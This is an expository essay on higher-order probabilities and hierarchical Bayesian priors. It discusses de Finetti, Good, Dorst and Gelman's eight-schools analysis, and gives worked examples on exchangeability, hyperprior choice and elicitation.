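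Henry Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987) proves that marginals of a joint distribution can always replace higher-order probabilities, and concludes that higher-order probabilities have no conceptual or computational advantage. The replacement is legitimate, and it should please anyone who wants every probability to concern something observable. The claim that higher orders have no advantage is less convincing, because de Finetti's representation theorem lets a person who regards tosses as exchangeable summarise their prices for every possible sequence in one curve over the bias. Few people could write down all those prices without such a curve.

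### Events that happen once

Many uncertain events can't be repeated like coin tosses. In his book *Probability Theory*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes compared the claim that a penny will land heads with the claim that there was once life on Mars. Someone might give both a probability of 1/2. A single fossil would greatly change their opinion about Mars, but hardly anything they could learn would change their opinion about the penny.

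Jaynes expressed the difference with a statement he called $A_p$. By definition, a person who accepts $A_p$ gives the event $A$ a probability of $p$, whatever other evidence they have. A person's distribution over $p$ is narrow for the penny and wide for Mars, and its average is 1/2 in both cases. No observation could verify $A_p$, so a direct bet on it would run into Marschak's problem. But a person can make a bet on past life on Mars that is called off unless a probe finds a certain mineral. If they would pay 80 cents for that bet and 50 for the plain one, the difference shows how easily new evidence would change their opinion.

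Pearl explains sureness in the same way, following de Finetti's 1977 suggestion. A person is unsure of a probability if they can think of fairly likely contingencies that would change it substantially. In his example, a coin comes from a dishonest gambler. Someone gives probability 0.8 to the coin being fair, 0.1 to a bias of 0.6 and 0.1 to a bias of 0.4. Their probability of heads has an average of 0.50 and a variance of 0.002, so the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.252. They would hardly consider these contingencies for an ordinary coin from their own pocket.

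The distribution depends on which contingencies the person counts. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if the coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, the probability of heads is 1 if it rings and 0 if it doesn't, so the person is as unsure about that probability as anyone can be, even if the coin is fair. De Finetti had warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any distribution. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event, such as the bell, and counts the event's causes and other possible causes of what people have already observed.

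This rule fits ordinary judgements about the coin, but it needs a causal model. Two people who assign the same probabilities to every observable event can have different causal models, so their second-order distributions may differ even though they would accept the same bets on those events. For an event that happens once, "the probability of the probability" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the evidence. The probabilities of the event given each possible piece of evidence are not ambiguous in this way.

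Halldén, in *Weight of Evidence*, objects to Woodbury's averaging for a different reason. A surgeon tells a patient that about one per cent of people die in a certain operation, then adds that the technique has recently improved. The second remark sounds like a judgement about how reliable the one per cent is, but it rests on additional information. Averaging the two judgements would make no sense, because the second corrects the first. Halldén is right about how people talk, but in Bayesian terms the surgeon has moved from the probability of death given the old records to its probability given the old records and the new technique. This is a change in first-order opinion, and the patient can act on the new figure without a second-order probability.

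### A hierarchy with no top

Savage's endless hierarchy is easiest to test with normal distributions. Suppose that a measurement $x$ varies around an unknown centre $\theta_1$, that $\theta_1$ varies around another unknown centre $\theta_2$, and so on for $n$ levels, with the last centre fixed at 10. If the errors at different levels are independent, their variances add, and averaging over every unknown centre leaves

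$$x\sim N(10,\;v_1+v_2+\dots+v_n).$$

A person can use this distribution to price a ticket that pays a dollar if the measurement is above 11. The table gives the price when the variances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and when they are all 1/2.

| Number of levels | Halving variances: total | Price | Constant variances: total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | $0.079 | 0.5 | $0.079 |
| 2 | 0.750 | $0.124 | 1 | $0.159 |
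| 5 | 0.969 | $0.155 | 2.5 | $0.264 |
| 10 | 0.999 | $0.159 | 5 | $0.327 |
| 100 | 1.000 | $0.159 | 50 | $0.444 |

The halving variances add up to 1, so the endless hierarchy gives the measurement an ordinary normal distribution. Its composite probabilities exist, as Savage expected, and a person can bet on all of them. The person can also ignore every level above the tenth, since together those levels would change the price by only about a hundredth of a cent.

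With constant variances, the total grows without limit. The price approaches 50 cents, and so does the price of a ticket on a measurement above a million. The probability of any finite range approaches zero. No ordinary probability distribution has all of these limits, because it would have to give zero probability to every finite range and still have a total probability of one. De Finetti might have allowed such prices, since he required probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, but they would be of little use for predicting a first measurement.

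The hierarchies become more useful after one measurement. Suppose the first measurement is 14 and the second has the same centre $\theta_1$. As the number of levels grows, the constant hierarchy's prediction for the second measurement approaches a normal distribution with mean 14 and variance 1, even though this hierarchy gives no sensible prediction for the first. The halving hierarchy's prediction approaches a normal distribution with mean 12 and variance 0.75.

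The halving hierarchy still depends on the fixed centre of 10. If the person chose 11 instead, the average prediction would rise by 1, however many levels lay in between. Shrinking variances limit how much the higher levels add to the spread, but they don't determine where the distribution should be centred.

In other hierarchies, even the starting point stops affecting the original statement's probability. *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2011) traces the objection to endless hierarchies from Hume to Savage and argues that such a hierarchy can still give the original statement a definite probability. Their *Biased Coins* (2014) supports this with a working model made of coin-making machines.

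A simple chain of such machines illustrates the idea. Each machine makes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 on one setting and 0.2 on the other, and a coin from the machine above it decides the setting. If that coin has probability $p'$ of landing heads, the coin below it has probability

$$p=0.9p'+0.2(1-p')=0.2+0.7p'.$$

Each step down the chain multiplies any difference at the top by 0.7. After ten steps, the probability of heads at the bottom is about 0.676 if the top coin landed heads and 0.648 if it landed tails. As the chain grows, both numbers approach 2/3. Someone who knows the machines can therefore work out the probability at the bottom without knowing anything about the top. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". They also show that an endless chain of reasons and an endless hierarchy of probability statements have the same mathematical form.

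Not every chain behaves this way. If the multipliers were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, as in the example of the fading doubts, at least half of any difference at the top would remain however long the chain became. The same multipliers that keep Hume's doubts from reducing a belief to nothing would leave this chain's result undetermined, because the result would always depend on the value at the top, and an endless chain has no top.

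Several philosophers doubt that the mathematics also answers the demand for reasons. Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, urge caution about what such results show. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that giving an example of an endless regress and claiming that it justifies its conclusion won't persuade anyone who doubts that regresses can justify anything. This caution seems reasonable. The chain of machines gives 2/3 only because every machine has the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and anyone who asks why they should believe that still needs an answer.

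### When to stop

The British statistician Irving John Good was much more receptive to hierarchies than Savage was. In 1950 he warned that higher "types" of probability might lead to logical difficulties, but by 1952 he was recommending them. He later joked that nobody could seriously put the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.3057876289. A person can at best say that the probability lies within some interval, and will often think the middle of the interval more likely than the ends, which is already a probability judgement of a higher type.

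Good accepted Woodbury's averaging but didn't consider it an objection. He used the hierarchy to help a person sharpen a vague opinion, so he wanted to end up with a single composite probability. If the person's opinions at the top level were still vague, the composite probability would be vague too.

Good also addressed the problem of an endless hierarchy. In 1952 he wrote "the higher the type the woollier the probabilities", but added that the woolliness matters less at higher types, provided the calculations don't become too complicated. He still stood by both remarks in 1980. By then the philosopher Isaac Levi had joked that Good would keep adding levels "until he gets tired". Good answered that he stops when he guesses that another level wouldn't be worth the effort.

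His rule is easy to apply in the halving hierarchy. A person with a few dollars at stake has no reason to spend an afternoon on the eleventh level to save a hundredth of a cent. With constant variances, a new level can still change the price after many others, so a person following the rule might continue for longer. The rule doesn't start a new regress, because the person only has to guess whether to continue, not how good that guess is.

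Good's claim that woolliness matters less at higher levels is therefore an assumption about how quickly the levels lose their influence. He had some evidence for it from the 1950s, when he estimated the probabilities of rare combinations in large tables of counts. His estimates hardly changed when he replaced one bell-like distribution in the model with a differently shaped one. He also argued that if the top levels mattered much, scientists would agree less often than they do. This argument is weaker, because a lot of data may lead even scientists with very different opinions to agree. Prem Goel and DeGroot later proved a precise result about how little can be learned about the higher levels from data.

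### A probability of what?

Whether a hierarchy can go on forever also depends on what the lower probabilities are. Good considered many of them physical. A coin may have a chance of landing heads, a mint may produce coins with various chances, and several mints may belong to one company. He described such cases as populations, superpopulations and "super-duper-populations". An opinion about a coin's chance is not itself a chance, so it doesn't automatically require another level of the same kind. A statistician adds a level when there is another group to describe, such as a group of mints, and can stop when there are no more. Someone who follows de Finetti and denies that chances exist can still use these levels to organise opinions about tosses.

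Other second-order probabilities concern a person's own present opinion. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Soshichi Uchii showed in 1973 that coherence requires a person's probability for a statement to be $p$ if and only if they are certain that it is $p$. Suppose a person has just announced a price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and will also sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if their price for rain is 60 cents. A bookmaker can buy the second ticket and collect the dollar at once. The person avoids this loss only by being certain of their own price. They must also be certain that they are certain, and so on. The hierarchy is therefore endless, but each new level adds nothing.

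Real people don't always know their own degrees of belief. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of belief independently of de Finetti, treated a degree of belief as a readiness to act, and people can be wrong about how they would act. Brian Skyrms drew on this idea in 1980 to defend degrees of belief about one's own degrees of belief. Someone who has never priced a ticket on rain might give a probability of 0.7 to buying one at 60 cents, and a friend can find out whether they would by offering it. The person could also be unsure of that 0.7, and then unsure of their doubt about it. But each of these is a separate question about how they would behave, and they can buy the first ticket without answering the later ones.

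A person may also defer to a better-informed expert. The logician Haim Gaifman made this precise in 1986. Under his axioms, if a person learns that the expert gives rain a probability of 0.8, their own probability should be 0.8. If they think the expert's probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, they should pay 60 cents for a ticket on rain, as Woodbury's averaging requires. The axioms also imply that the expert is practically certain of their own probabilities, so the person gains nothing new by adding a further level of probabilities about what the expert thinks those probabilities are.

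The regress is hardest to stop when the lower probability is the opinion a person *ought* to have, given their evidence. *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) argues that people can reasonably be unsure what that opinion is. Suppose two judges have the same evidence and standards. If one learns that the other is less confident that the defendant is liable, this should affect her own confidence. But if she were certain what the evidence supported, she could ignore the disagreement.

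Woodbury's averaging can fail in such cases. In one of Dorst's examples, a pilot is fairly confident that 10,000 feet is a safe altitude, and then hears over the radio that a lack of oxygen may be affecting their judgement. The evidence supports a probability of either 0.7 or 0.6. Suppose it in fact supports 0.7, and also supports being 75 per cent sure that 0.7 is right and 25 per cent sure that 0.6 is. The average of the two is

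$$0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.6=0.675,$$

which is not the 0.7 that the pilot ought to have. The mismatch arises because 0.7 and 0.6 already include the pilot's doubts. In Dorst's model, a pilot who learned that 0.7 was right would lose those doubts and move to 0.8, and one who learned that 0.6 was right would move to 0.4. The average of 0.8 and 0.4, with the same weights, is 0.7. Using a result of Samet's, Dorst proves that if a person knows the simpler averaging rule always holds, they must be certain that the right opinion includes no doubt about what the right opinion is.

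The pilot can therefore keep asking what they ought to think about the altitude, what they ought to think about that, and so on, and the answers needn't become trivial. The mathematics remains manageable because Dorst's model has only four possibilities, and a table of sixteen numbers determines the pilot's probabilities at every level. Landing safely would settle a bet on the altitude, but the pilot has no bet that would settle which opinion the evidence supports.

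De Finetti could avoid this regress because he denied that evidence requires a coherent person to hold any particular opinion. Avoiding it was harder for Good, who thought it "mentally healthy" to treat one's own probabilities as estimates of the ones justified by logic. The same difference matters when a statistician worries that a hyperprior is wrong. If the worry is that the mint's coins vary more than the hyperprior suggests, tossing more of its coins will help. If the worry is that the evidence supported a different hyperprior from the start, those tosses can show how well each hyperprior predicted them, but not which one the statistician should have chosen.

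## What does a hyperprior say about observable data?

De Finetti's representation theorem derives a prior from a person's opinions about the tosses of one coin. A hyperprior concerns a population of coins, so deriving one requires opinions about the tosses of several coins together.

### From one coin to many

In a passage that Fortini and Petrone quote, de Finetti starts with the example of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, a person may treat all the tosses as exchangeable, whichever coin they come from. If they are completely different, the tosses of one may be no evidence about the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one still affect the person's opinion of the other, but less directly than the other coin's own tosses do.

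In all three cases, the order of the results from each coin makes no difference. De Finetti called this judgement *partial exchangeability*. The groups could also be tosses of one coin by different people, or at different temperatures.

The representation theorem extends to this case. If coin $j$ shows a particular sequence with $s_j$ heads in $n_j$ tosses, the probability of all the results together is

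$$\int \prod_j p_j^{\,s_j}(1-p_j)^{\,n_j-s_j}\,dF(p_1,\dots,p_m),$$

where $F$ is now a joint prior over all the biases. For coins that look exactly alike, $F$ allows only equal biases. For unrelated coins, it makes the biases independent.

A hierarchical model needs one more judgement, that the coins are interchangeable. This too is an opinion about tosses: if somebody swapped the complete record of one coin with the complete record of another, the probability of the whole set of results would stay the same. If the supply of coins has no end, the biases are then exchangeable, and the theorem applies a second time:

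$$dF(p_1,\dots,p_m)=\int \prod_j dG(p_j)\;dH(G).$$

Here $G$ describes how the biases vary from coin to coin, and $H$ is a hyperprior, a distribution over the possible $G$s. The person has arrived at $H$ without considering a bet on a mint.

In *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, Bernardo (1996) takes these two steps for patients' responses to a drug, treating the patients within each ethnic group as exchangeable, and the groups' average responses as exchangeable too. The result is very general because $G$ could have any shape. To get a normal distribution of group averages, Bernardo adds the assumption that their mean and standard deviation capture everything relevant about them. He also stresses that the theorem proves that a prior exists without specifying it. Two people who make the same judgements of exchangeability can therefore have very different hyperpriors.

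The groups are not always interchangeable. Fortini and Petrone describe a drug trial in several hospitals. If every hospital gives the same dose, a person may have no reason to distinguish between the hospitals. If the doses differ, the person will probably expect similar results from hospitals with similar doses, and the simple hierarchical model no longer represents their opinion.

### Three variances and three observations

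The normal distribution makes it easy to see what each level contributes. Suppose several clinics measure their patients' response to a drug. Patient $j$ in clinic $i$ has the response

$$x_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible clinics, $a_i$ is the amount by which clinic $i$ differs from it, and $e_{ij}$ is the amount by which the patient differs from the clinic's average. The three terms are independent. Their variances are 1 for $\mu$, 4 for $a_i$ and 9 for $e_{ij}$, and the expected response is 100. The distribution of $\mu$ is the hyperprior.

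The variance of a single observation is the sum of the three variances, $1+4+9=14$. The *covariance* of two observations measures how much they tend to depart from their expected values together, and only the terms they share contribute to it. Two patients in the same clinic share $\mu$ and $a_i$, so their covariance is $1+4=5$. Patients in different clinics share only $\mu$, so their covariance is 1.

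We can also calculate the three variances from a person's opinions about three patients, two from one clinic and one from another. The covariance between patients at different clinics is the variance of the hyperprior, 1. Subtracting it from the covariance between patients at the same clinic gives $5-1=4$, the variance between clinics. Subtracting the same-clinic covariance from the total variance for one patient gives $14-5=9$, the variance between patients within a clinic.

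These opinions affect the person's predictions and bets. If the first patient's response is 114, the expected response of the next patient in the same clinic rises from 100 to 105, and that of a patient in another clinic rises to 101. Before any measurements, the person should pay about 31 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if two patients in the same clinic both respond above 100, and about 26 cents if the patients are in different clinics. Someone certain that $\mu$ was 100 would pay 25 cents for the ticket on different clinics, and results from one clinic would not change their expectations for another.

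The model cannot represent every coherent opinion about two clinics. If they compete for the healthiest patients, a person may expect one to do badly when the other does well, so the covariance between their results is negative. To represent this opinion, the model would need a hyperprior with negative variance, which is impossible. As with short sequences of tosses, the opinion is coherent only because the number of clinics is limited.

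### A hyperprior on the spread

So far, we have treated the variance between clinics, $\tau^2$, as known. It is usually unknown, so we give it a hyperprior. This hyperprior is an opinion about how much the clinics differ, and its effects appear in comparisons between pairs of clinics.

Take four clinics with $n$ patients each. Let $D_1$ be the difference between the average responses in the first two clinics, and $D_2$ the difference between those in the other two. The overall average $\mu$ cancels out of both differences. If $\tau^2$ is known, then

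$$E(D_1^2\mid\tau^2)=E(D_2^2\mid\tau^2)=2\tau^2+\frac{2\times 9}{n},$$

and the two differences are independent, because the pairs have no clinic in common. If $\tau^2$ is unknown, both squared differences depend on it. The last term is a constant and doesn't affect the covariance, so

$$\text{Cov}(D_1^2,D_2^2)=\text{Cov}(2\tau^2,2\tau^2)=4\,\text{Var}(\tau^2).$$

The left-hand side involves only measurable averages. The variance of the hyperprior therefore determines how strongly a large gap between one pair of clinics should lead a person to expect a large gap between another pair.

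Suppose Ann is certain that $\tau^2$ is 4, while Bob thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 7. Bob's mean for $\tau^2$ is also 4, so they agree on the variance of 14 and the covariances of 5 and 1. But Bob's hyperprior has a variance of 9, so his covariance for the squared differences is 36, while Ann's is zero.

With nine patients in each clinic, Ann and Bob would each pay about 11 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first two clinics' averages differ by more than 5. If they do differ by more than 5, Ann will still pay 11 cents for the same ticket on the other two clinics, but Bob will now pay 20, because a large gap is much more probable if $\tau^2$ is 7.

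### Hierarchies with the same predictions

A person can change a hierarchy without changing any of its predictions. In the clinic example, $\mu$ has a normal distribution with mean 100 and variance 1. Someone could add a level by giving $\mu$ a normal distribution with variance 1/2 around an unknown centre, and giving that centre a normal distribution with mean 100 and variance 1/2. The two variances add up to 1, so $\mu$ has the same overall distribution as before, and the price of any bet on the patients stays the same.

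The extra level would affect predictions if the clinics were in several countries. Clinics in one country could share a value of $\mu$, while the countries shared only the new centre. Patients in different clinics in the same country would then have a covariance of 1, and patients in different countries a covariance of 1/2. A level has its own observable consequences only if some observations share that level but not the one below it.

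Statisticians sometimes add redundant parameters deliberately. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) writes each group's departure from the average as a product, $a_i=\xi\eta_i$, partly because this speeds up the computation. As with the salmon counts, the data depend only on the product, so two statisticians can have different hyperpriors for $\xi$ and $\eta_i$ and still make identical predictions.

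### One draw from the top

A hyperprior affects predictions, but it doesn't follow that we can learn a correct hyperprior from data. Suppose Bob has infinitely many clinics, each with infinitely many patients. He will eventually know every clinic's average and therefore the variance between them. If the variance turns out to be 7, he will be certain that $\tau^2=7$, and so will someone who initially gave that value a probability of only 1/10.

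The data contain many patients and many clinics, but only one value of $\tau$. They can show what that value is, but not how often it would occur, or whether that question makes sense. Fortini and Petrone make a similar point about a single exchangeable sequence. A person who saw all of it would learn which of the distributions allowed by the prior the observations followed, but would not see the prior. A hyperprior on $\tau$ is like a forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain on a particular day, which will happen only once.

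Sometimes the data can't determine even the single value. *Why won't you cheat with me?*, a post on Gelman's blog, mentions a common family of models for random curves in which measuring one curve at more and more points within a fixed interval never determines all the parameters of the process that produced it. Determining them all requires measuring new curves.

When several quantities share a hyperprior, each is a draw from it, and together they can provide evidence about it. Gelman gives an example with nine values of $\tau$ instead of one, from an experiment on a five-by-five grid of plots, each split in two. The nine values are standard deviations for different sources of variation, such as rows, columns and treatments. He gave them a common distribution, a *half-Cauchy*, which is highest at zero and has a long tail to the right. Its scale $A$ sets how widely it spreads. The data gave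 an estimate of 1.8 for $A$, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 to 5.1.

Here the distribution of the $\tau$s is partly empirical. But $A$ needed a distribution too, and Gelman chose a flat one. The experiment contains only one value of $A$, so the same problem arises one level up. However many levels a model has, the data include only one draw from the distribution at the top.

### How much data reveal about each level

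Goel and DeGroot (1981) proved that data generally provide less information about the higher levels of a hierarchy than about the lower ones. Cozzi (2010), in *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures*, gives a short proof for one measure, mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Let $X$ be the data, $\theta$ the group averages and $\phi$ the hyperparameters. One can add up the information that $X$ provides about $\theta$ and $\phi$ together in either order:

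$$I(X;\theta)+I(X;\phi\mid\theta)=I(X;\phi)+I(X;\theta\mid\phi).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who knew the group averages would learn nothing more about the hyperparameters from individual observations. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore $I(X;\phi)$ is at most $I(X;\theta)$, and the same argument applies at every step up the hierarchy.

In the clinic example with known variances, one patient's response provides about 0.32 bits of information about that clinic's average and 0.05 bits about $\mu$. It reduces the variance of the clinic's average by 36 per cent and the variance of $\mu$ by 7 per cent. An unlimited number of patients from the same clinic would determine its average exactly, but would reduce the variance of $\mu$ only from 1 to 0.8. Reducing it further requires data from more clinics, and even knowing the averages of eight clinics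 exactly would leave a variance of 1/3.

Goel and DeGroot's theorem holds for a large family of measures of the distance between the prior and posterior distributions, both for each data set and on average. Goel also showed that when two people with the same model see different data, their posterior distributions differ less at higher levels. But Cozzi notes that the theorem does not hold for some other measures of information. For instance, the expected fall in variance depends on the units, so expressing the higher of two levels in millimetres instead of metres could reverse their order.

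The theorem limits how much the data can change a hyperprior, but not how much the hyperprior affects the conclusions, so it does not establish Good's view that vagueness matters less at higher levels. If the conclusions depend on the hyperprior and the data can barely correct a bad choice, the theorem is a reason to choose the hyperprior more carefully.

### Eight schools

Gelman tested how much the choice matters on a well-known data set from experiments that Donald Rubin described in 1981. Eight American schools had coached students for the verbal part of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which is scored from 200 to 800. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains that each school's effect was estimated by comparing coached and uncoached students, after adjusting for their scores on earlier tests. The estimates ranged from a loss of 3 points to a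 gain of 28, with standard errors between 9 and 18.

We don't know how much of this variation is real. If $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true effects, is zero, coaching works equally well everywhere and the best estimate for every school is 7.7 points. If $\tau$ is very large, the best estimate for each school is its own result. The table shows how well different values of $\tau$ fit the data compared with $\tau=0$, for all eight schools and for the first three alone. The last column gives the estimated effect, based on all eight schools, for the school that reported a gain of 28 points. The calculations assume a flat prior for the average effect.

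| $\tau$ | Relative likelihood, eight schools | Relative likelihood, three schools | Estimate for the school with 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 21.0 |
| 30 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 24.1 |
| 100 | 0.000004 | 0.05 | 27.6 |

Data from eight schools make values above 20 improbable but hardly distinguish between values below 5. Below 5, the conclusions depend mostly on the hyperprior.

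Gelman compared three hyperpriors that statisticians had used when they wanted the data to decide. The first was flat over all positive values of $\tau$, and it gave a posterior mostly below about 20, with a small tail above. The other two were *inverse-gamma* distributions for $\tau^2$, which are popular because they simplify computation. With both parameters equal to 1, this distribution puts 94 per cent of its probability on $\tau$ between 0.5 and 5. The posterior closely matched it, so the data had contributed very little. With both parameters equal to 0.001, a standard choice in the examples for a widely used program, the hyperprior was even more sharply peaked near zero and distorted the results further.

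With the flat hyperprior, the probability that $\tau$ exceeds 10 is about 21 per cent after seeing the data. With the first inverse-gamma distribution, it is about 0.2 per cent. The expected effect in the school that reported 28 points also falls, from about 11 points to about 8, which is enough to change a bet on the average effect in another large group of students there.

Making the inverse-gamma parameters smaller does not solve the problem. As they approach zero, the prior becomes flat on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 as much weight as the range from 1 to 10. There are infinitely many such tenfold ranges below 1, and the data fit all of them about equally well, because no finite set of data can rule out $\tau=0$. The posterior therefore puts more and more of its probability near zero.

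The flat hyperprior has the opposite weakness. For large $\tau$, the likelihood falls roughly in proportion to $1/\tau^{J-1}$, where $J$ is the number of schools. With eight schools, it falls so fast that large values of $\tau$ hardly matter. With three, the table shows that the likelihood at $\tau=100$ is still a twentieth of the likelihood at zero, although Gelman considered 100 a realistic upper limit for a test like this. With two, the area under the likelihood curve is infinite, so the flat hyperprior gives no usable posterior distribution.

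For three schools, Gelman used a half-Cauchy distribution with a scale of 25, which kept the plausible values and removed much of the unrealistic tail. He intended it to contain less information than he had about coaching, rather than to describe his actual opinion. He generally advised starting with a flat hyperprior on $\tau$ and using something like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

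Polson and Scott (2012) similarly argued, in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default at the top of a hierarchy. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal distribution instead, which has a much shorter tail. Gelman objected to the inverse-gamma because of how it affected estimates, not because he had changed his mind about schools.

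### Priors estimated from frequencies

When there are many groups, a statistician can estimate the distribution of the group averages from the data and use it as the prior, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. It appeals to people who distrust personal probabilities, because the prior describes how often different values occur in a real population. Richard von Mises, a leading defender of the view that probabilities are frequencies, accepted Bayes' theorem in such cases. According to Good's history of the subject in *Bayesian Statistics* (Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, 1980), von Mises wrote in 1942 that the idea of non-empirical priors "cannot be strongly enough refuted".

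Alan Turing had used the method a year earlier, in classified work. Good later published it with examples that included animal species. Suppose that somebody catches $N$ animals, and that $n_r$ species appear exactly $r$ times. Turing estimated the proportion of the whole population that belongs to each of those species as

$$\frac{(r+1)\,n_{r+1}}{N\,n_r}.$$

If 60 species appear once and 24 appear twice in a sample of 1,000 animals, each species seen once makes up an estimated 0.08 per cent of the population, compared with 0.1 per cent of the sample. By the same reasoning, the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is about $n_1/N$, or 6 per cent, whereas it would be zero if estimated from the sample proportions alone.

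Herbert Robbins later found the same formula for a closely related problem, which shows why it works. Suppose that each species has its own average number of appearances $\lambda$, that the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, and that $F$ describes how $\lambda$ varies between species. Then the expected value of $\lambda$ for a species seen $r$ times is

$$E(\lambda\mid r)=\frac{\int \lambda\,e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{r}/r!\;dF(\lambda)}{\int e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{r}/r!\;dF(\lambda)}=(r+1)\,\frac{P(r+1)}{P(r)}.$$

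$P(r)$ is the probability that a species appears $r$ times, and the observed counts provide an estimate of it. The prior $F$ no longer appears in the answer, so we don't need to know or assume its shape.

Good distinguished empirical Bayes from his own hierarchies of opinion because it uses only physical probabilities. Melvin Novick of the University of Iowa, who commented on Good's paper, disliked the name. He thought the method was no more empirical than any other statistical work with hierarchical models, and that some versions were a mild form of cheating because they treat an estimate from the sample as if it were known. But he conceded that these versions often work well, sometimes better than a fully Bayesian analysis with a careless choice at the top level.

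The eight schools example shows what Novick meant by cheating. The best-fitting value of the standard deviation $\tau$ is zero. A statistician who plugged in that value would conclude that coaching adds 7.7 points in every school, and would be certain that the schools do not differ. But a $\tau$ of 5 fits the data four fifths as well. A hyperprior allows for both values, and the statistician has to decide how much weight to give each, because eight schools provide too little evidence to determine the weights.

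## Can people state a hyperprior by judging observable quantities?

Teachers may know a lot about coaching, but few have an opinion about $\tau$, the standard deviation of coaching's true effects across schools. In a discussion published by Bernardo and colleagues, the statistician Seymour Geisser called explaining a hyperparameter to an investigator "a sure ticket to non-communication". He said that investigators think about observables and can answer questions about them directly.

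*Predictive elicitation* follows this advice. An interviewer asks an expert about observable quantities, then looks for a prior or hyperprior whose predictive distribution fits the answers. Kadane and Wolfson (1998), in *Experiences in Elicitation*, contrast predictive elicitation with structural elicitation, in which the expert answers questions about the parameters.

### Imaginary results

Good described a simple version in 1950 and called it the device of imaginary results. A person who can't put a number on a prior probability imagines the result of an experiment, judges what they would believe after seeing it, and uses Bayes' theorem backwards to find what they must believe now. Suppose someone can't say how probable it is that a coin has two heads, but would think it as likely as not only after seeing ten heads in a row. If the only alternative is a fair coin, ten heads multiply the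 odds that the coin has two heads by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so the person's present odds must be 1 to 1,024.

The device also works for a prior over a coin's bias. Suppose a person gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss, and says that after a head they would give a second head 0.7. If their prior is a beta distribution, then

$$\frac{a}{a+b}=0.6,\qquad \frac{a+1}{a+b+1}=0.7.$$

Substituting $a=0.6(a+b)$ into the equation on the right gives $a+b=3$, so $a=1.8$ and $b=1.2$. This prior implies a probability of 0.45 for heads after a tail, and the interviewer can ask whether the person agrees.

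Small changes in the answers can change $a+b$ a lot. If the person's initial probability is $m$ and their revised probability is $q$, then $a+b=(1-q)/(q-m)$. When $m=0.6$, saying 0.65 instead of 0.70 raises the sum from 3 to 7, and saying 0.61 raises it to 39. People tend to revise their opinions too little when they imagine data, which is known as conservatism, so an interviewer who ignores this tendency will conclude that they are surer of the coin's bias than they are. Edwards, who had advised Marschak simply to ask people for their opinions, studied conservatism with a colleague in 1964. Garthwaite and Dickey (1990), in *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models*, designed their questions to limit it.

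Stating a hyperprior also requires a judgment about a second coin. Suppose both coins come from one mint, and the person says that a head on the first would raise their probability of heads on the second from 0.60 to 0.64. The covariance between tosses of different coins is then $0.6\times0.64-0.6^2=0.024$. Between tosses of the same coin, where a head raises the probability to 0.70, the covariance is $0.6\times0.70-0.6^2=0.060$. As with the clinics, the smaller covariance is the variance of the hyperprior for the mint's average probability of heads, and the remaining 0.036 comes from differences between the mint's coins.

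If the hyperprior for the average is a beta distribution, it must be Beta(5.4, 3.6). If the person also treats the mint's concentration $\kappa$ as known, $\kappa$ must be 5. Three answers about heads and tails therefore determine a complete hyperprior, but only under these two assumptions, which the person never stated.

### Good's guessed quartiles

Good used a less direct question for data with more than two categories, such as the species of the next animal in a trap. With $t$ categories and a prior that treats them all alike, a common estimate of the probability of category $i$ is

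$$\frac{n_i+k}{N+tk},$$

where $n_i$ of the $N$ observations fall in that category. If $k$ is zero, the estimate is the sample proportion. The larger $k$ is, the closer the estimates are to one another. Other statisticians had proposed fixed values for $k$, but Good was convinced that it needed a hyperprior.

People usually stay noncommittal about a positive quantity $k$ by giving it a density proportional to $1/k$. The area under that curve is infinite, so Good could not use it to test whether all the categories are equally probable. He replaced it with a *log-Cauchy* distribution, in which the logarithm of $k$ follows a bell-shaped curve with very long tails. He set its two parameters by guessing the quartiles of the *repeat rate*, $\sum p_i^2$, assuming that the categories are not all equally probable.

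For a given $k$, the average repeat rate is $(k+1)/(tk+1)$. Suppose there are ten species, and someone thinks the repeat rate has a one in four chance of being below 0.12 and a one in four chance of being above 0.20. Setting the average equal to each of these values gives approximate quartiles for $k$ of 4.4 and 0.8. They are approximate because populations with the same $k$ have somewhat different repeat rates. The log-Cauchy distribution with these quartiles has a median of about 1.9.

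The repeat rate is the probability that two independent draws fall in the same category. People can observe it only when they can count the whole population, such as all the letters in a book. Otherwise it is a function of unobservable probabilities, and so is itself a parameter. People can still observe whether two draws match, but from a bet on a single pair one can learn only the average of a person's distribution for the repeat rate, just as with a coin's bias and a bet on a single toss. To restate Good's quartiles as a judgement about observables, one could ask about the fraction of matches in many thousands of pairs, as Schlaifer did for heads.

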